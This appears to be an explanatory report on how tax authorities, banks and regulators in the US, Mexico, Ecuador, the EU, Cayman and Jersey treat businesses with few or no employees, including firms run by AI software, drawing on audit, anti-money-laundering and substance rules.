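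The IRS tracks issues with codes that examiners enter by hand, so some examiners may have looked at the owner's pay without entering the code. The IRS reviewed 20 of the cases and found six in which the company had paid the shareholder a wage and issued a W-2, but had probably reported the wage on another line of its return.

The records could also overstate how often examiners considered officer compensation. Many entries had the code for it but an amount of zero, so TIGTA suspected that some examiners had entered the code without considering the issue. The 44% is therefore better evidence of poor records than of how often examiners overlooked a missing wage.

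### The IRS unit that selects for missing officer pay

The IRS treats missing officer compensation as a warning sign. Its employment tax unit uses filters to find S corporations that report none. From fiscal year 2016 to 2018, the unit closed 12,362 examinations of officer compensation, which brought an average of $17,726 per return.

Field examiners recorded the issue another 2,846 times on returns for tax years 2015 to 2017. TIGTA estimated that the two groups together examined officer compensation on about 0.1% of S corporation returns.

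That estimate covers all S corporations, including the half that reported officer compensation. If all 15,208 examinations had concerned companies with one shareholder and no officer compensation, the rate for those companies would have been about one in 290. The true rate could be lower, because some examinations concerned wages that were too low rather than missing, or higher, because others were still open when TIGTA counted. Field examiners looked at about one S corporation return in 470 for any reason. A missing wage may therefore make an audit more likely, but the chance remains very small.

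The IRS could not examine all of these companies. TIGTA's 266,095 returns average almost 89,000 a year, while field examiners examined 9,556 S corporation returns of all kinds in fiscal year 2019. At that pace, they would need more than nine years to examine one year of TIGTA's returns.

### Why the IRS rejected three recommendations

TIGTA made five recommendations, and the IRS disagreed with the three about officer compensation. The first was that the IRS reassess the risk and change its examination plan to match. TIGTA had noted that IRS staff identified officer compensation as an issue in only 14% of the S corporation returns they reviewed for examination, although 30% of all returns had one shareholder and no officer compensation.

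The IRS thought 14% was enough. It relied on a Treasury study that found fewer than 9% of S corporations had issued no W-2s to their shareholders. TIGTA replied that the study used data from 2013 and that the IRS should make its own estimate. The study had also counted 371,000 S corporations with labour costs but no W-2s for owners or anyone else. The IRS noted that such a company could have a valid reason for issuing none, such as using another firm to run its payroll.

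TIGTA also wanted the IRS to consider a threshold, such as a certain level of profit or distributions, to help staff decide when to examine the owner's pay. The IRS answered that its agents already had training on the subject, and that a threshold might make them pass over more serious problems on the same return.

The third recommendation was to use the employment tax unit's results to develop alternatives to a full examination. One possibility was a "soft notice", a letter asking the owner to check the return for errors. IRS officials feared that such letters could make payroll tax harder to collect later, because a 1978 law protects some employers who have treated workers consistently and had a reasonable basis for doing so. The IRS said it would consider alternatives after finishing a project on officer compensation begun in August 2020.

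The effort each case takes probably matters too, because an examiner has to determine what one person did and what that work was worth. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in *Tax Gap* (2009) that S corporations had underreported shareholders' pay by a net $23.6 billion over 2003 and 2004. IRS officials and others told GAO that deciding on adequate pay was highly subjective. GAO also found that examiners who documented some analysis of the owner's pay were more likely to change it, so some owners may keep their tax savings because nobody checked their pay. The IRS's inaction is therefore weak evidence that it accepts companies that pay no wages.

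### Audits since 2021

The August 2020 project had assigned only 269 returns for examination by the time of TIGTA's audit, and its staff hadn't known about the employment tax unit's work on the same problem. *Treasury watchdog* (2021), an analysis by the accounting firm RSM, suggested that the IRS might share TIGTA's concern even though it had rejected the recommendations. In May 2024, Hamann and Morse's *IRS tech targets S Corp officer compensation* was still warning accountants about a "recently launched" project. The IRS doesn't appear to have published any results.

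Meanwhile, audits of S corporations have become rarer. The table uses figures from the IRS and includes audits still open in September 2025.

| Tax year | S corporation returns | Audited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,487,336 | 9,977 | 1 in 450 |
| 2016 | 4,592,042 | 10,370 | 1 in 440 |
| 2017 | 4,725,684 | 7,864 | 1 in 600 |
| 2018 | 4,874,996 | 5,760 | 1 in 850 |
| 2019 | 4,940,351 | 4,958 | 1 in 1,000 |

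Most of this decline came before the job cuts of 2025. The number of IRS employees working on examinations and collections fell from 27,217 in late 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. TIGTA (2026) found that about a third of revenue agents, who audit businesses, left the agency. The programme for partnerships and other businesses that pass their profit to their owners lost more than 20% of its 1,079 employees during 2025, according to another TIGTA review (2026).

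The IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits of all kinds in 2025 than in 2024, according to *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, a Reuters story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue had risen 12% in the first five months of fiscal year 2026. But most of that revenue comes from collecting tax that the IRS already knows people owe, so the increase is poor evidence about audits.

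The budget makes a quick recovery unlikely. The IRS expects to spend $5.1 billion on enforcement in fiscal year 2026, down from $7.2 billion the year before, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* reports that the Trump administration has asked for a further 18% cut in enforcement for 2027.

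### Automated selection

Software could make up for some of the lost staff, since comparing millions of returns takes much less work than examining them. The IRS has long used a formula to score returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax. Since 2017 it has also developed models to detect unusual relationships between the lines of a return. In a 2018 pilot on individual returns, one such model was better than human reviewers at selecting issues to examine, and fewer of the resulting audits ended without a change.

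TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) reviewed three AI projects for choosing returns to audit, which covered individuals, ordinary corporations with $10 million to $250 million in assets, and large partnerships. None covered S corporation returns. A model could still flag an S corporation's owner, whose individual return might show a large business profit and no wages. The IRS had no adequate way to tell whether its models worked better in practice than the methods they replaced.

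The IRS may have other tools that it hasn't disclosed. It had 126 AI applications in use in June 2025, according to *AI at the IRS*, a summary of a GAO report from the accountants' society TSCPA. Money reports that 65 of the agency's AI uses were either too sensitive to report publicly or exempt from public reporting as research. Money also reports that the IRS paid the data company Palantir $1.8 million under a contract to test three AI models for selecting cases.

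About half of S corporations report no officer compensation, so its absence alone would not be an anomaly. A model would have to combine it with something less common, such as high receipts and large distributions. The employment tax unit's examinations brought in more than $17,000 each, which suggests that this could work. But somebody would still have to find out what the owner did for the company.

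### If nobody did the work

The reasonable pay rule exists to tax the work of people who don't take a wage, so it is a poor fit for a firm where no person works. To decide how much of a shareholder's income should be wages, the IRS looks at three main sources of the company's receipts: the shareholder's own services, other employees' services, and "capital and equipment". Only the first leads directly to a wage for the shareholder. The IRS guidance doesn't mention AI systems, but money earned by software that the company owns or rents seems to belong with capital and equipment.

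The IRS also expects a wage for administrative work, such as managing the employees or assets that bring in the money. Suppose an AI system earns an S corporation $400,000 a year, and its only shareholder spends two hours a week checking the accounts. At $75 an hour, reasonable pay would be $7,800 a year, with payroll tax of about $1,200. A shareholder who did no work, or did only minor work and was not entitled to pay, would not count as an employee.

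An AI-run firm could therefore report a large profit and no wages, and owe no payroll tax. Its return would look the same as that of a company whose owner worked full-time without a wage, and the IRS's filters could select either one. The examiner would then ask what work the owner did, and a truthful answer would reveal that an AI system ran the business. That might end the payroll tax inquiry, because the examiner's job is to find unpaid tax, not to decide who should run a company.

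An S corporation can't be entirely without people, though, because its shareholders must be individuals, estates or certain trusts. They can't be other companies or foreigners who live abroad. TIGTA found 151 S corporations that appeared to have such foreign shareholders, and the IRS agreed to write to them. An AI-run S corporation would normally have at least one named person who reported its profit and could answer questions about it.

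This rule doesn't apply to other kinds of business. A sole proprietor can't be their own employee and pays self-employment tax on the profit instead, so it doesn't matter that the owner has no wage. Most nonemployer firms are sole proprietorships. Partners don't receive wages from their own partnership either, and those who work in it generally pay self-employment tax on their share of the profit.

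C corporations usually have the opposite problem. The company pays tax on its profit, and shareholders pay tax again on dividends. Wages reduce the company's taxable profit, so owners may be tempted to pay themselves too much. The IRS often worries that owners' pay at these companies is excessive, as Glen Davis explains in *S corporation reasonable compensation*. A C corporation that paid its owner nothing would have no wages to deduct and would pay more corporate tax.

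## Do banks treat a business without staff as suspicious?

Banks care about missing employees for a different reason than the IRS does. Criminals pass money through companies to hide where it came from, and a company that exists only on paper needs no staff. FATF and Egmont Group's *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) includes "No personnel (or only a single person as a staff member)" among its signs of a shell company. The next two signs are that the company pays no taxes, pension contributions or social benefits, and that it has no physical presence. The sign about personnel is the strongest evidence against the claim that nobody looks at headcount.

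The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The Egmont Group is a network of the national agencies that receive reports of suspicious transactions. Their members submitted 106 case studies for a report on hidden company ownership, and the two organisations based the list on those cases and on discussions with officials and businesses. The list therefore mostly describes companies that had already come to the authorities' attention. It gives no count for each sign, so it doesn't show how many of the cases involved a company without staff.

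Some lawful, openly run firms would match the entry on staff, including Ben Broca's AI company and XTX Markets' two trading companies. Medvi wouldn't match because it has two employees, although it took in forty times as much as Broca expected his company to.

Other entries are just as broad, including a Gmail address, no trace on sites such as LinkedIn, and an address that many other companies share. An honest one-person business could match all of these. Few genuine businesses would match the entries for a company that does no real business or one that money merely passes through. An AI-run firm with paying customers wouldn't match those two either, but it might match the entries about people, such as a director who plays no active part in the company or can't be reached, or a client who avoids personal contact without a good reason.

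### From a red flag to a report

The FATF can't give orders to banks. National regulators write their own guidance, and banks turn parts of it into questions for new customers and rules for the software that monitors payments. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 19-18* suggests that American brokers who notice a red flag consider investigating further, carrying out more due diligence or filing a suspicious activity report.

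These reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. A broker must file one about transactions of at least $5,000 if it has reason to suspect that they involve criminal money or are meant to get around the reporting rules. It must also file if it can find no reasonable explanation for transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose or are unusual for that customer. Banks follow similar rules.

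All of these tests concern transactions, so a company can't meet them just by having no employees. But a lack of employees can make a payment harder to explain. Suppose a consultancy receives $4 million in a year and has one consultant, who charges $100 an hour. One person working 2,000 hours could bill $200,000, so a bank might well ask who did the other $3.8 million of work. The same $4 million would be less odd for somebody who sells an app. An AI-run consultancy could truthfully answer that software did the work, but the bank would have to decide whether to believe it.

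### American guidance on shell companies

FinCEN's *Potential Money Laundering Risks Related to Shell Companies* (2006) tells banks that people form most shell companies for legitimate reasons, and that the guidance isn't meant to encourage banks to refuse them. It defines a shell company as a private company or trust that typically has no physical presence beyond a mailing address and generates little or no independent economic value. The definition doesn't mention employees. A software business run from its owner's living room may have little physical presence, but it isn't a shell in this sense if customers are paying for a product.

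FinCEN also listed eight features that came up repeatedly in suspicious activity reports about shell companies. They include wire transfers whose sender or recipient the bank couldn't identify, one company paying an unusually large number and variety of recipients, and high-value payments between shell companies for no apparent reason. A lack of staff is not on the list. The list is twenty years old, and banks may not have mentioned staffing because they often don't know a customer's headcount, but it is direct evidence of what they reported about shell companies.

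None of the more than 80 red flags in FINRA's notice is about staff either. Payroll comes up once, as one of the innocent reasons for a customer to make many small transfers. Neither FinCEN nor FINRA explains why it leaves staff out, but one reason may be that so many American firms have no employees.

### Moody's Shell Company Indicator

At least one private screening tool goes further than the American guidance. Moody's, the data firm that produced the shell-company figures for Panama and the UK, sells a Shell Company Indicator that checks for seven kinds of unusual behaviour, most of which concern owners, directors and registration. For example, one firm registered more than 10,000 companies within nine days, all with the same name, director and address.

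The seventh kind is "financial anomalies". Moody's says this flag appears when a company's operating revenue is higher than normal for its number of employees, which is why some people expect an AI-run firm to stand out.

Moody's *Looking inside the shell* gives the results from November 2023, when the tool covered more than 485 million companies and other entities.

| Flags raised | Companies | Share of all entities |
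|---|---|---|
| One | 19 million | 1 in 26 |
| Two or more | More than 900,000 | 1 in 540 |
| Three | 34,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Four | 162 | 1 in 3 million |
| Five | 6 | 1 in 81 million |

No company raised six or seven. The database has since grown to more than 580 million entities, but Moody's doesn't appear to have published newer counts.

A minimal-staff firm with an ordinary owner and address would probably raise only the revenue flag, which would put it among the 19 million. Moody's specialists think a company with two or more flags may be more likely to be a shell, though the flags don't prove it. The most common pair is unusual directorships and mass registration, neither of which depends on staffing. Moody's gives no separate count for the revenue flag.

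Moody's example of that flag is a Chinese maker of textiles and clothing with more than $2 billion in revenue and one employee. One person couldn't produce that much, so the company might be a front for something illegal, the sales arm of a group whose factory workers are on another company's payroll, or a business whose headcount was recorded wrongly. Moody's doesn't say which. An error is plausible, because the tool also found thousands of directors recorded as aged zero or as older than anyone has ever been.

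The flag also requires revenue and employee figures, which private American companies generally don't have to publish. Moody's sells the tool, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. It doesn't report how often its customers refuse to deal with a company because of the revenue flag.

### What a bank asks at the start

A bank collects much of its information about a business when the business opens an account. According to FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, the important questions are what type of business it is, what the account is for, where the money comes from and how the owner became wealthy. The bank may also ask for the company's founding documents, a directors' resolution authorising the account, or the appointment of someone to sign for the company.

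American banks must also find out who owns a corporate customer and verify those owners' identities. This requirement dates from May 2018, according to Mondaq's *FFIEC publishes customer due diligence and beneficial ownership overviews and examination procedures*. It generally covers anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it.

None of these questions is about the number of employees, though a bank may ask. FFIEC's *BSA/AML Examination Manual* (2021) tells examiners to assess how a bank evaluates customers by their individual characteristics. A bank therefore need not treat a one-person company that sells software the same as one that wires money abroad for strangers.

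The rule on owners would probably be a bigger obstacle to an AI-run firm than its lack of staff, because the bank needs the name of a person who runs the company, even if that person does very little.

### Comparing payments with the profile

The answers a customer gives the bank at the start become the bank's profile of that customer. FinCEN's *Guidance on Obtaining and Retaining Beneficial Ownership Information* (2010) tells banks to use customer information for monitoring and to look for discrepancies.

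The owner of the online lamp shop, for example, might tell the bank to expect about $7,500 a month from one marketplace and regular payments to one supplier. If sales grew tenfold, the bank's software might raise an alert. An analyst would see that the money still came from the marketplace and that payments to the supplier had grown too. The analyst might ask the owner for sales records, and would then probably close the alert.

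If the shop instead received $400,000 from a company that had nothing to do with lamps and sent it abroad the next day, the amount, the sender and the speed would all conflict with the profile, however many people the shop employed. The bank might ask for an explanation, file a suspicious activity report or close the account. The law forbids the bank to tell the customer if it files a report.

An AI-run firm that switched from lamps to consulting and then to currency trading would keep departing from the business it had described to the bank. Those changes could easily prompt more questions than its lack of staff.

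### The Corporate Transparency Act

The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, did use headcount. It was meant to expose the people behind anonymous shell companies by requiring companies to report their owners to FinCEN. It exempted 23 kinds of organisation, including banks, registered broker-dealers and "large operating companies".

According to FinCEN's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2025), large operating companies were exempt from reporting their owners. To qualify, a company needed more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, a physical office there, and more than $5 million in US sales on its previous year's tax return. A company with two employees could not qualify even with $400 million in sales, so Medvi would have had to report its owner unless another exemption applied.

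The Act treated employees as evidence that a company was real. But it didn't single out firms with high revenue and few staff, because about 32.5 million companies had to report, most of them small. They only had to identify themselves and the people behind them. A broker-dealer with one employee was exempt, presumably because it already had a regulator.

The guide assumed that every reporting company would have at least one individual with substantial control. Its definition of control covered human senior officers and important human decision-makers. An AI-run firm would have had to report its officers even if they made no decisions.

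Reporting began in January 2024, and court orders interrupted it the following winter. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing the requirement against American companies and then exempted them. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that a final rule made the exemption permanent on August 14, 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the old rule "a burdensome reporting requirement for millions of law-abiding business owners", according to Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026).

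The rule still covers about 28,000 foreign companies registered in the United States, according to FinCEN estimates from a lawsuit against the rule, cited in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (Randall, 2026). The headcount test still matters for these companies. A foreign company with three American employees must report its foreign owners, while one with 25 can be exempt if it also meets the office and sales requirements.

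FinCEN also plans to delete the reports that American companies and individuals have already filed, and expects to finish by February 2027. Randall puts the number of reports at about 15 million.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia filed the lawsuit on October 27, 2026. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they want the court to strike down the 2025 and 2026 rules. They also object to the deletion. The Oregon Department of Justice argues in *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) that the Act helps police and prosecutors catch criminals. The case appears to still be open.

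The Act is still law, and Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear two cases against it. If the states win, American companies with high revenue and few staff may have to report their owners again.

Banks must still identify a company's owners themselves. Since February 2026, however, FinCEN has let them skip this check when an existing customer opens another account, unless the bank has reason to doubt the earlier information or its own risk procedures call for the check. FinCEN still has to revise the rule, so the requirements may change again.

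### How often does a bank refuse?

There don't seem to be any published figures on how often banks refuse or report customers for having no staff. Suspicious activity reports are confidential, and a bank that turns a customer away may not say why.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment with shell companies. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up a variety of these companies and used them to ask for accounts at all the world's internationally connected banks. Some of the companies posed a high risk of corruption or terrorist financing, some suggested tax evasion, and others looked harmless. Banks following the international rules should have been much more careful with the risky ones.

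An earlier version of the research found that banks were "remarkably insensitive to risk in opening accounts", according to Nielson (2021). Other scholars surveyed by the researchers had predicted otherwise. The researchers explained the result by saying that bank staff follow standard procedures whatever the customer's risk. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), published by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, concluded that banks were turning a blind eye to risky customers.

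The published version is less damning. Findley and colleagues found that banks did respond to risks linked to a company's country, although the effects were small, and that offers of more revenue didn't easily sway them.

The experiment varied the risk that a company posed, but every company was a shell, so the results can't show whether a bank would have treated a firm with fifty employees better. But if signs of corruption or terrorist financing made only a small difference, having no staff probably wouldn't make a large one. The requests also came before any money had moved, so the banks had no payments to compare with what the customer had told them.

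## Which tax laws treat a lack of staff as a sign of sham?

Mexico's tax law goes much further than the bank guidance on shell companies. Article 69-B of the Federal Fiscal Code lets the tax authority presume that a company's sales never happened if the company lacked the staff or equipment to make them. The American rules on owners' wages, by contrast, apply to work that someone did.

The article targets companies that sell fake invoices. Suppose a builder buys an invoice for 1 million pesos of consulting that never took place. The builder deducts the million from its profit, which saves 300,000 pesos at Mexico's 30% corporate tax rate, and claims back the 160,000 pesos of value-added tax shown on the invoice. If it pays the seller 100,000 pesos, it gains 360,000 pesos. The seller needs no employees because it delivers nothing.

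### How Article 69-B works

The article dates from a December 2013 reform. As set out in *Problemas de la aplicación de presunciones en la evasión fiscal* (Yaber Coronado, 2025), it applies when the tax authority (SAT) detects that a taxpayer has issued invoices without the assets, staff, infrastructure or capacity, "directly or indirectly", to deliver what the invoices describe. It also applies to taxpayers the SAT can't locate.

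*La materialidad y sus implicaciones conforme al artículo 69-b del código fiscal* (Ordaz Mota, Díaz Torres and colleagues, 2023) gives the deadlines, which the code sets in working days.

1. The SAT notifies the taxpayer electronically and publishes its name as a suspect on its website and in the official gazette.
2. The taxpayer has 15 days to send evidence and can have five more by asking.
3. The SAT then has 50 days to decide. It can request more evidence, which stops the clock for up to ten days. If it misses the deadline, the presumption lapses.
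4. If the evidence doesn't persuade the SAT, it puts the taxpayer on a definitive list, at least 30 days after telling it the result.
5. The taxpayer's customers then have 30 days to prove that they received the goods or services, or to correct their own tax returns.

Once a company is on the definitive list, its invoices, including those from earlier years, have no tax effect. The SAT cancels the digital certificate the company needs to issue invoices, so the company can hardly go on trading. It also loses access to public contracts, and its shareholders may become liable for its taxes. A customer who keeps the deduction but can't prove the purchase took place may be fined 55% to 75% of the invoice amount.

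The SAT can also rely on documents from people who took no part in the fraud, and can keep their names confidential, according to the text of the code published by SEFIPLAN, a state finance ministry.

### The 2026 reform

Officials came to think Article 69-B was too slow. Ramírez Medellín explains in *Código Fiscal de la Federación 2026* (2026) that new ghost companies appeared faster than the SAT could deal with the old ones. The SAT had also lost many court cases because the law didn't define a false invoice, and a technically perfect invoice could describe a sale that never took place.

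Since January 1, 2026, invoices have had to record real transactions, and any that don't are legally false. A new Article 49 Bis, in the Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones* (2025), lets inspectors visit a business they suspect of issuing false invoices. The business can't issue invoices once it receives the inspection order. It has five working days after the visit to offer evidence, and the procedure must end within 24 working days, compared with up to 80 under Article 69-B.

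If the inspectors find nobody at the address, they send the order electronically and return within three working days after it takes effect. If they still can't carry out the visit, the SAT declares the invoices false without any further step.

Customers are worse off too. They have 30 calendar days to reverse their deductions, or they lose the use of their own invoicing certificates. Ramírez Medellín points out that they can't defend themselves by proving that the purchase was real, as they can under Article 69-B. CEFP's *Reforma al Código Fiscal de la Federación 2026* (2025), a note from the budget research office of Mexico's lower house, describes the reform's proposed sentence of two to nine years in prison for issuing, buying or using false invoices.

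Article 49 Bis doesn't mention staff. The SAT could still cite a lack of employees as its reason for a visit, but the visit is supposed to establish whether the sales were real. Article 69-B also remains in force. In July, El Imparcial's *El SAT detectó 289 contribuyentes por presunto uso de facturas falsas* (2026) reported that the SAT had started the Article 69-B procedure against 169 companies and 120 people that year. In August, its *SAT publica tres nuevos contribuyentes con facturas falsas* (2026) reported that the SAT had named three more taxpayers under Article 49 Bis.

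### Who ends up on the list

At the end of February 2026, the definitive list had 11,422 taxpayers, and another 912 were suspects, according to *Indicadores fiscales y de cumplimiento tributario* (2026), a bulletin from the Mexican accountants' institute (IMCP). The list includes individuals as well as companies, but its total is still less than half of one percent of the number of registered companies in Mexico, which is about 2.6 million.

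Patiño (2026), in *El SAT intensifica su lucha contra antifactureras*, reports that the SAT listed 903 ghost companies between January and June 12, up from no more than 500 a year since 2021. The annual number peaked at about 3,000 in 2017. Michell (2026), in *SAT incluye a 45 contribuyentes en lista por facturas falsas*, reports that the SAT added another 45 taxpayers in December.

The companies on the list usually have other problems besides missing staff. An adviser to the accountants' institute told Patiño that about 300 companies listed over three months had no staff, assets or infrastructure, and that the SAT couldn't find them when it tried to check. El Imparcial's *SAT incluyó en su lista negra a 92 empresas* (2026) reported on another 92 in November. Of these, 76 had never answered the SAT's notice, and the other 16 answered but couldn't show that their transactions had taken place.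 A genuine business would have a strong reason to reply, because it would otherwise lose the ability to invoice.

But the SAT does make mistakes. By February 2026, 340 taxpayers had persuaded it to drop the presumption and 1,651 had won an appeal or a court case, together about one in seven of the cases that had ended. Some of these taxpayers may have won because the SAT missed a deadline or made a procedural mistake, so they weren't necessarily all honest. But some honest firms may have closed before they could appeal.

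### Is the presumption badly built?

Yaber Coronado argues that Article 69-B isn't a proper legal presumption. In a proper one, somebody first proves a basic fact, and a set legal conclusion follows. Here the basic fact is a lack of capacity, but the article doesn't specify how much capacity is enough or whether a company must lack staff, assets and infrastructure all at once. The SAT decides both, mostly from its own databases.

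One of her examples resembles the firms in this report. A company with four people and three computers sells software and invoices 20 million pesos (about $1 million) in a year. The SAT decides that this is too much revenue for so few resources and publishes the company's name. Yaber Coronado argues that the SAT would need to know the company's contracts and how similar software businesses operate to make that inference properly, and that its databases don't contain this information.

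She also thinks the company could not really defend itself. In her view, it could prove that it had a hundred employees instead of four, but not that four were enough because its sales were automated and its product ran in the cloud. This is probably an overstatement, because the article lets taxpayers submit any evidence they consider relevant and counts capacity that a company has "indirectly". In another of her examples, a grain dealer with no trucks or employees can rebut the presumption by showing that it hired other firms to store and deliver the grain.

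Her criticism of the timing is harder to answer. A company can't challenge its place on the first list in court, even though the publicity may already be driving customers away. It can challenge the SAT's final decision, but the consequences of the definitive list take effect before the case ends. Mexico's Supreme Court upheld the article in 2015 because taxpayers can rebut the presumption. Yaber Coronado replies that a rebuttal does little good when the SAT judges its own accusation and the company is harmed before it decides.

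Ordaz Mota and colleagues object that the law doesn't define "materiality", the word that officials and courts use for proof that a transaction was real. They cite a ruling that lets the SAT presume that sales are fictitious if the premises lack the size, infrastructure or employees to support them. They recommend keeping evidence such as contracts, emails, bank statements, payroll records and attendance lists. A company without employees could have all of these except the payroll records and attendance lists.

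Even Yaber Coronado accepts that the inference can be reasonable when a company has no assets but invoices large sums. She mainly objects to it when a company has some resources but the SAT considers them too few. A software company that rents its servers and owns only a laptop would be close to the case where she thinks suspicion is fair.

The law also gives customers a reason to check on their suppliers. *Lucha antifactureras pega a empresas, sortean listas negras del SAT* (Patiño, 2026) describes legitimate companies that now monitor the lists to avoid trouble. A cautious customer might prefer a supplier with an office and staff to one without them, even if the SAT had never questioned the second supplier.

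### How Ecuador found 811 ghost firms

Ecuador targeted the same fraud in 2016, but it looked mainly at invoices. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) describes what is known of the method, parts of which are secret.

The tax authority drew up a list of candidates from audits, whistle-blowers and tax records. It looked in particular for firms that reported little or no income although other firms claimed to have bought a lot from them. It then tried to contact the candidates and published a list of those that it couldn't find at their registered address and that didn't answer emails. Firms listed by mistake could prove that they existed, and 811 ghost firms remained at the end.

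About 7% of the candidates, or roughly 60 firms, dropped out. This isn't quite an error rate, because some of the 60 may have dropped out simply because they answered an email before anyone accused them in public, and a genuine firm that never saw the list might still be among the 811.

Carrillo and colleagues don't mention a lack of employees among the criteria. A ghost firm probably had none, but the authority didn't need to know that, because the mismatch in the invoices was much more direct evidence of fraud. The mismatch would also have identified a ghost firm that put a few people on its payroll for show.

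The researchers later found other odd features in the invoices. Many were for round amounts or came near the end of the tax year, when a customer knows how much profit it wants to hide. An unusually large number were for just under $5,000, above which Ecuador required firms to pay through the financial system.

The authority then wrote to more than 1,500 of the ghost firms' customers and told them to correct their returns. Many ignored the letter, but those that responded added $20.6 million in tax within three months, an average of over $44,000 each. The customers were mostly established businesses that the authority could find, whereas a ghost firm can vanish and reappear under another name.

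### The EU's Unshell proposal

In December 2021 the European Commission proposed a directive, known as Unshell, against a different use of empty companies. In these cases the income is real, but it passes through a country where the company receiving it does almost nothing.

Suppose a French company owes a €10 million dividend to an investor outside the EU, and France would withhold 15%, or €1.5 million. The investor sets up a company in another EU country to receive the dividend. EU rules generally exempt dividends between parent companies and their subsidiaries from this tax, so France may collect nothing. If the second country also lets the money leave untaxed, the investor has saved €1.5 million with a company that may consist of a letterbox and a bank account. France can already refuse the exemption, but it has to prove abuse in each case.

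Under Unshell, a company would have had to report on its substance only if it passed through all three of these gateways:

- More than 75% of its revenue over the previous two years was mainly passive income, such as dividends, interest, royalties or rent.
- At least 60% of that income came from or went to other countries, or most of certain assets were abroad.
- It had outsourced both its day-to-day administration and its decisions on significant functions.

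The proposal exempted listed companies, many regulated financial firms and any company with at least five full-time employees working only on the activity that produced the income.

A company that had to report would have declared whether it had its own premises, an active bank account in the EU, and suitable people. It could have met the last requirement if most of its employees lived nearby, or if it had one qualified director who lived near enough to do the job, actively made decisions and didn't also work for unrelated companies. The Commission was therefore willing to accept a company with no employees, as long as someone was really directing it.

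A company that lacked any one of these would have counted as a shell unless it could show, for example, that it had genuine business reasons for its structure. Other EU countries could then have ignored it for tax purposes and refused it the benefits of tax treaties and of the EU rules on dividends, interest and royalties. In the example, France could have taxed the dividend as if it had gone straight to the investor. The company would still have existed and owed tax at home.

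EU tax directives need the agreement of every member state, and governments argued about the tests and penalties for more than three years before giving up in June 2025. The finance ministers' report on tax said that Unshell would overlap with existing rules and add to companies' paperwork, and that clearer disclosure rules might achieve the same aim.

Those disclosure rules, called DAC6, require advisers and sometimes taxpayers to report cross-border arrangements that have certain "hallmarks". One hallmark already covers chains of companies without "adequate staff, equipment, assets and premises", but only if the chain also hides the real owners. The EU doesn't appear to have added Unshell's tests to the hallmarks since. The Commission has been working on a wider revision of the tax cooperation rules, which could revive the idea.

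### Economic substance in Cayman and Jersey

Some low-tax jurisdictions have a staffing test in force. The Cayman Islands have no corporate income tax, and Jersey taxes most companies at 0%. Under pressure from the EU, which was drawing up a blacklist of tax havens, both passed economic substance laws that took effect in 2019. The laws require certain companies to have enough people, premises and activity in the jurisdiction to match the income they report there.

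The laws apply to listed activities: banking, insurance, fund management, finance and leasing, headquarters services, shipping, holding companies, intellectual property, and distribution and service centres for related companies. A multinational group can easily move these activities on paper. A restaurant in Jersey isn't covered, because it has to serve its customers there.

A company on the list must carry out its core work on the island and direct the business from there, including by holding enough board meetings with directors physically present. It must also have adequate spending, premises and employees for the activity. "Adequate" means enough for the purpose, and neither law sets a number. A company that makes two large loans a year might need only part of one person's time, while a bank would need a full staff. The test is less demanding for companies that only hold shares, many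 of which have no employees by design.

Outsourcing counts if the provider does the work on the island and the company supervises it. Under Jersey's law, the employees may work for somebody else. A company with no employees can therefore pass the test by paying a local firm, but two clients can't both count the same hour of an employee's time. Work outsourced to another country doesn't count towards the core activities.

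In Cayman, a company that fails the substance test faces a penalty of about $12,000 in the first year and $122,000 if it fails again, and a court can eventually order it struck off. Both islands also inform the tax authorities in the countries where the company's owners are based. Those authorities may then look at whether the profit should be taxed there, which probably worries a large group more than the penalty does.

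### An honest software firm under each rule

The table shows how each place's tax laws would probably treat a company that sells booking software to 2,000 dentists for €50 a month each, or €1.2 million a year. The company has no employees, and its only director is its owner, who works from home. Software on rented servers handles sales, support and billing.

| Rule | Does the lack of staff matter? | What would probably decide the outcome |
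|---|---|---|
| Mexico, Article 69-B | Yes, it can trigger the presumption | Proof that the dentists paid for the software and used it |
| Mexico, Article 49 Bis | Only if it makes the SAT suspicious | Whether somebody receives the inspectors and proves the sales |
| Ecuador's 2016 campaign | Not a stated criterion | Whether declared sales match customers' purchases, and whether the firm can be reached |
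| EU, Unshell (dropped) | Not if the owner actively runs the firm | Whether the owner has outsourced the decisions |
| Cayman and Jersey | Only in a listed activity | Whether people on the island do the core work |

In Mexico the company should be able to win by showing payments from 2,000 unrelated dentists and records of their logins. A seller of false invoices would be unlikely to operate this way, because each dentist could deduct only €600 a year and all 2,000 would have to take part in the fraud. But the owner would have about three weeks to assemble the evidence, or only five working days after a visit under Article 49 Bis. A suspension of 24 working days lasts nearly five weeks, long enough for the company to miss a month's invoices to every customer. The company could lose without anyone looking at its software if the owner was travelling and nobody opened the door on either visit.

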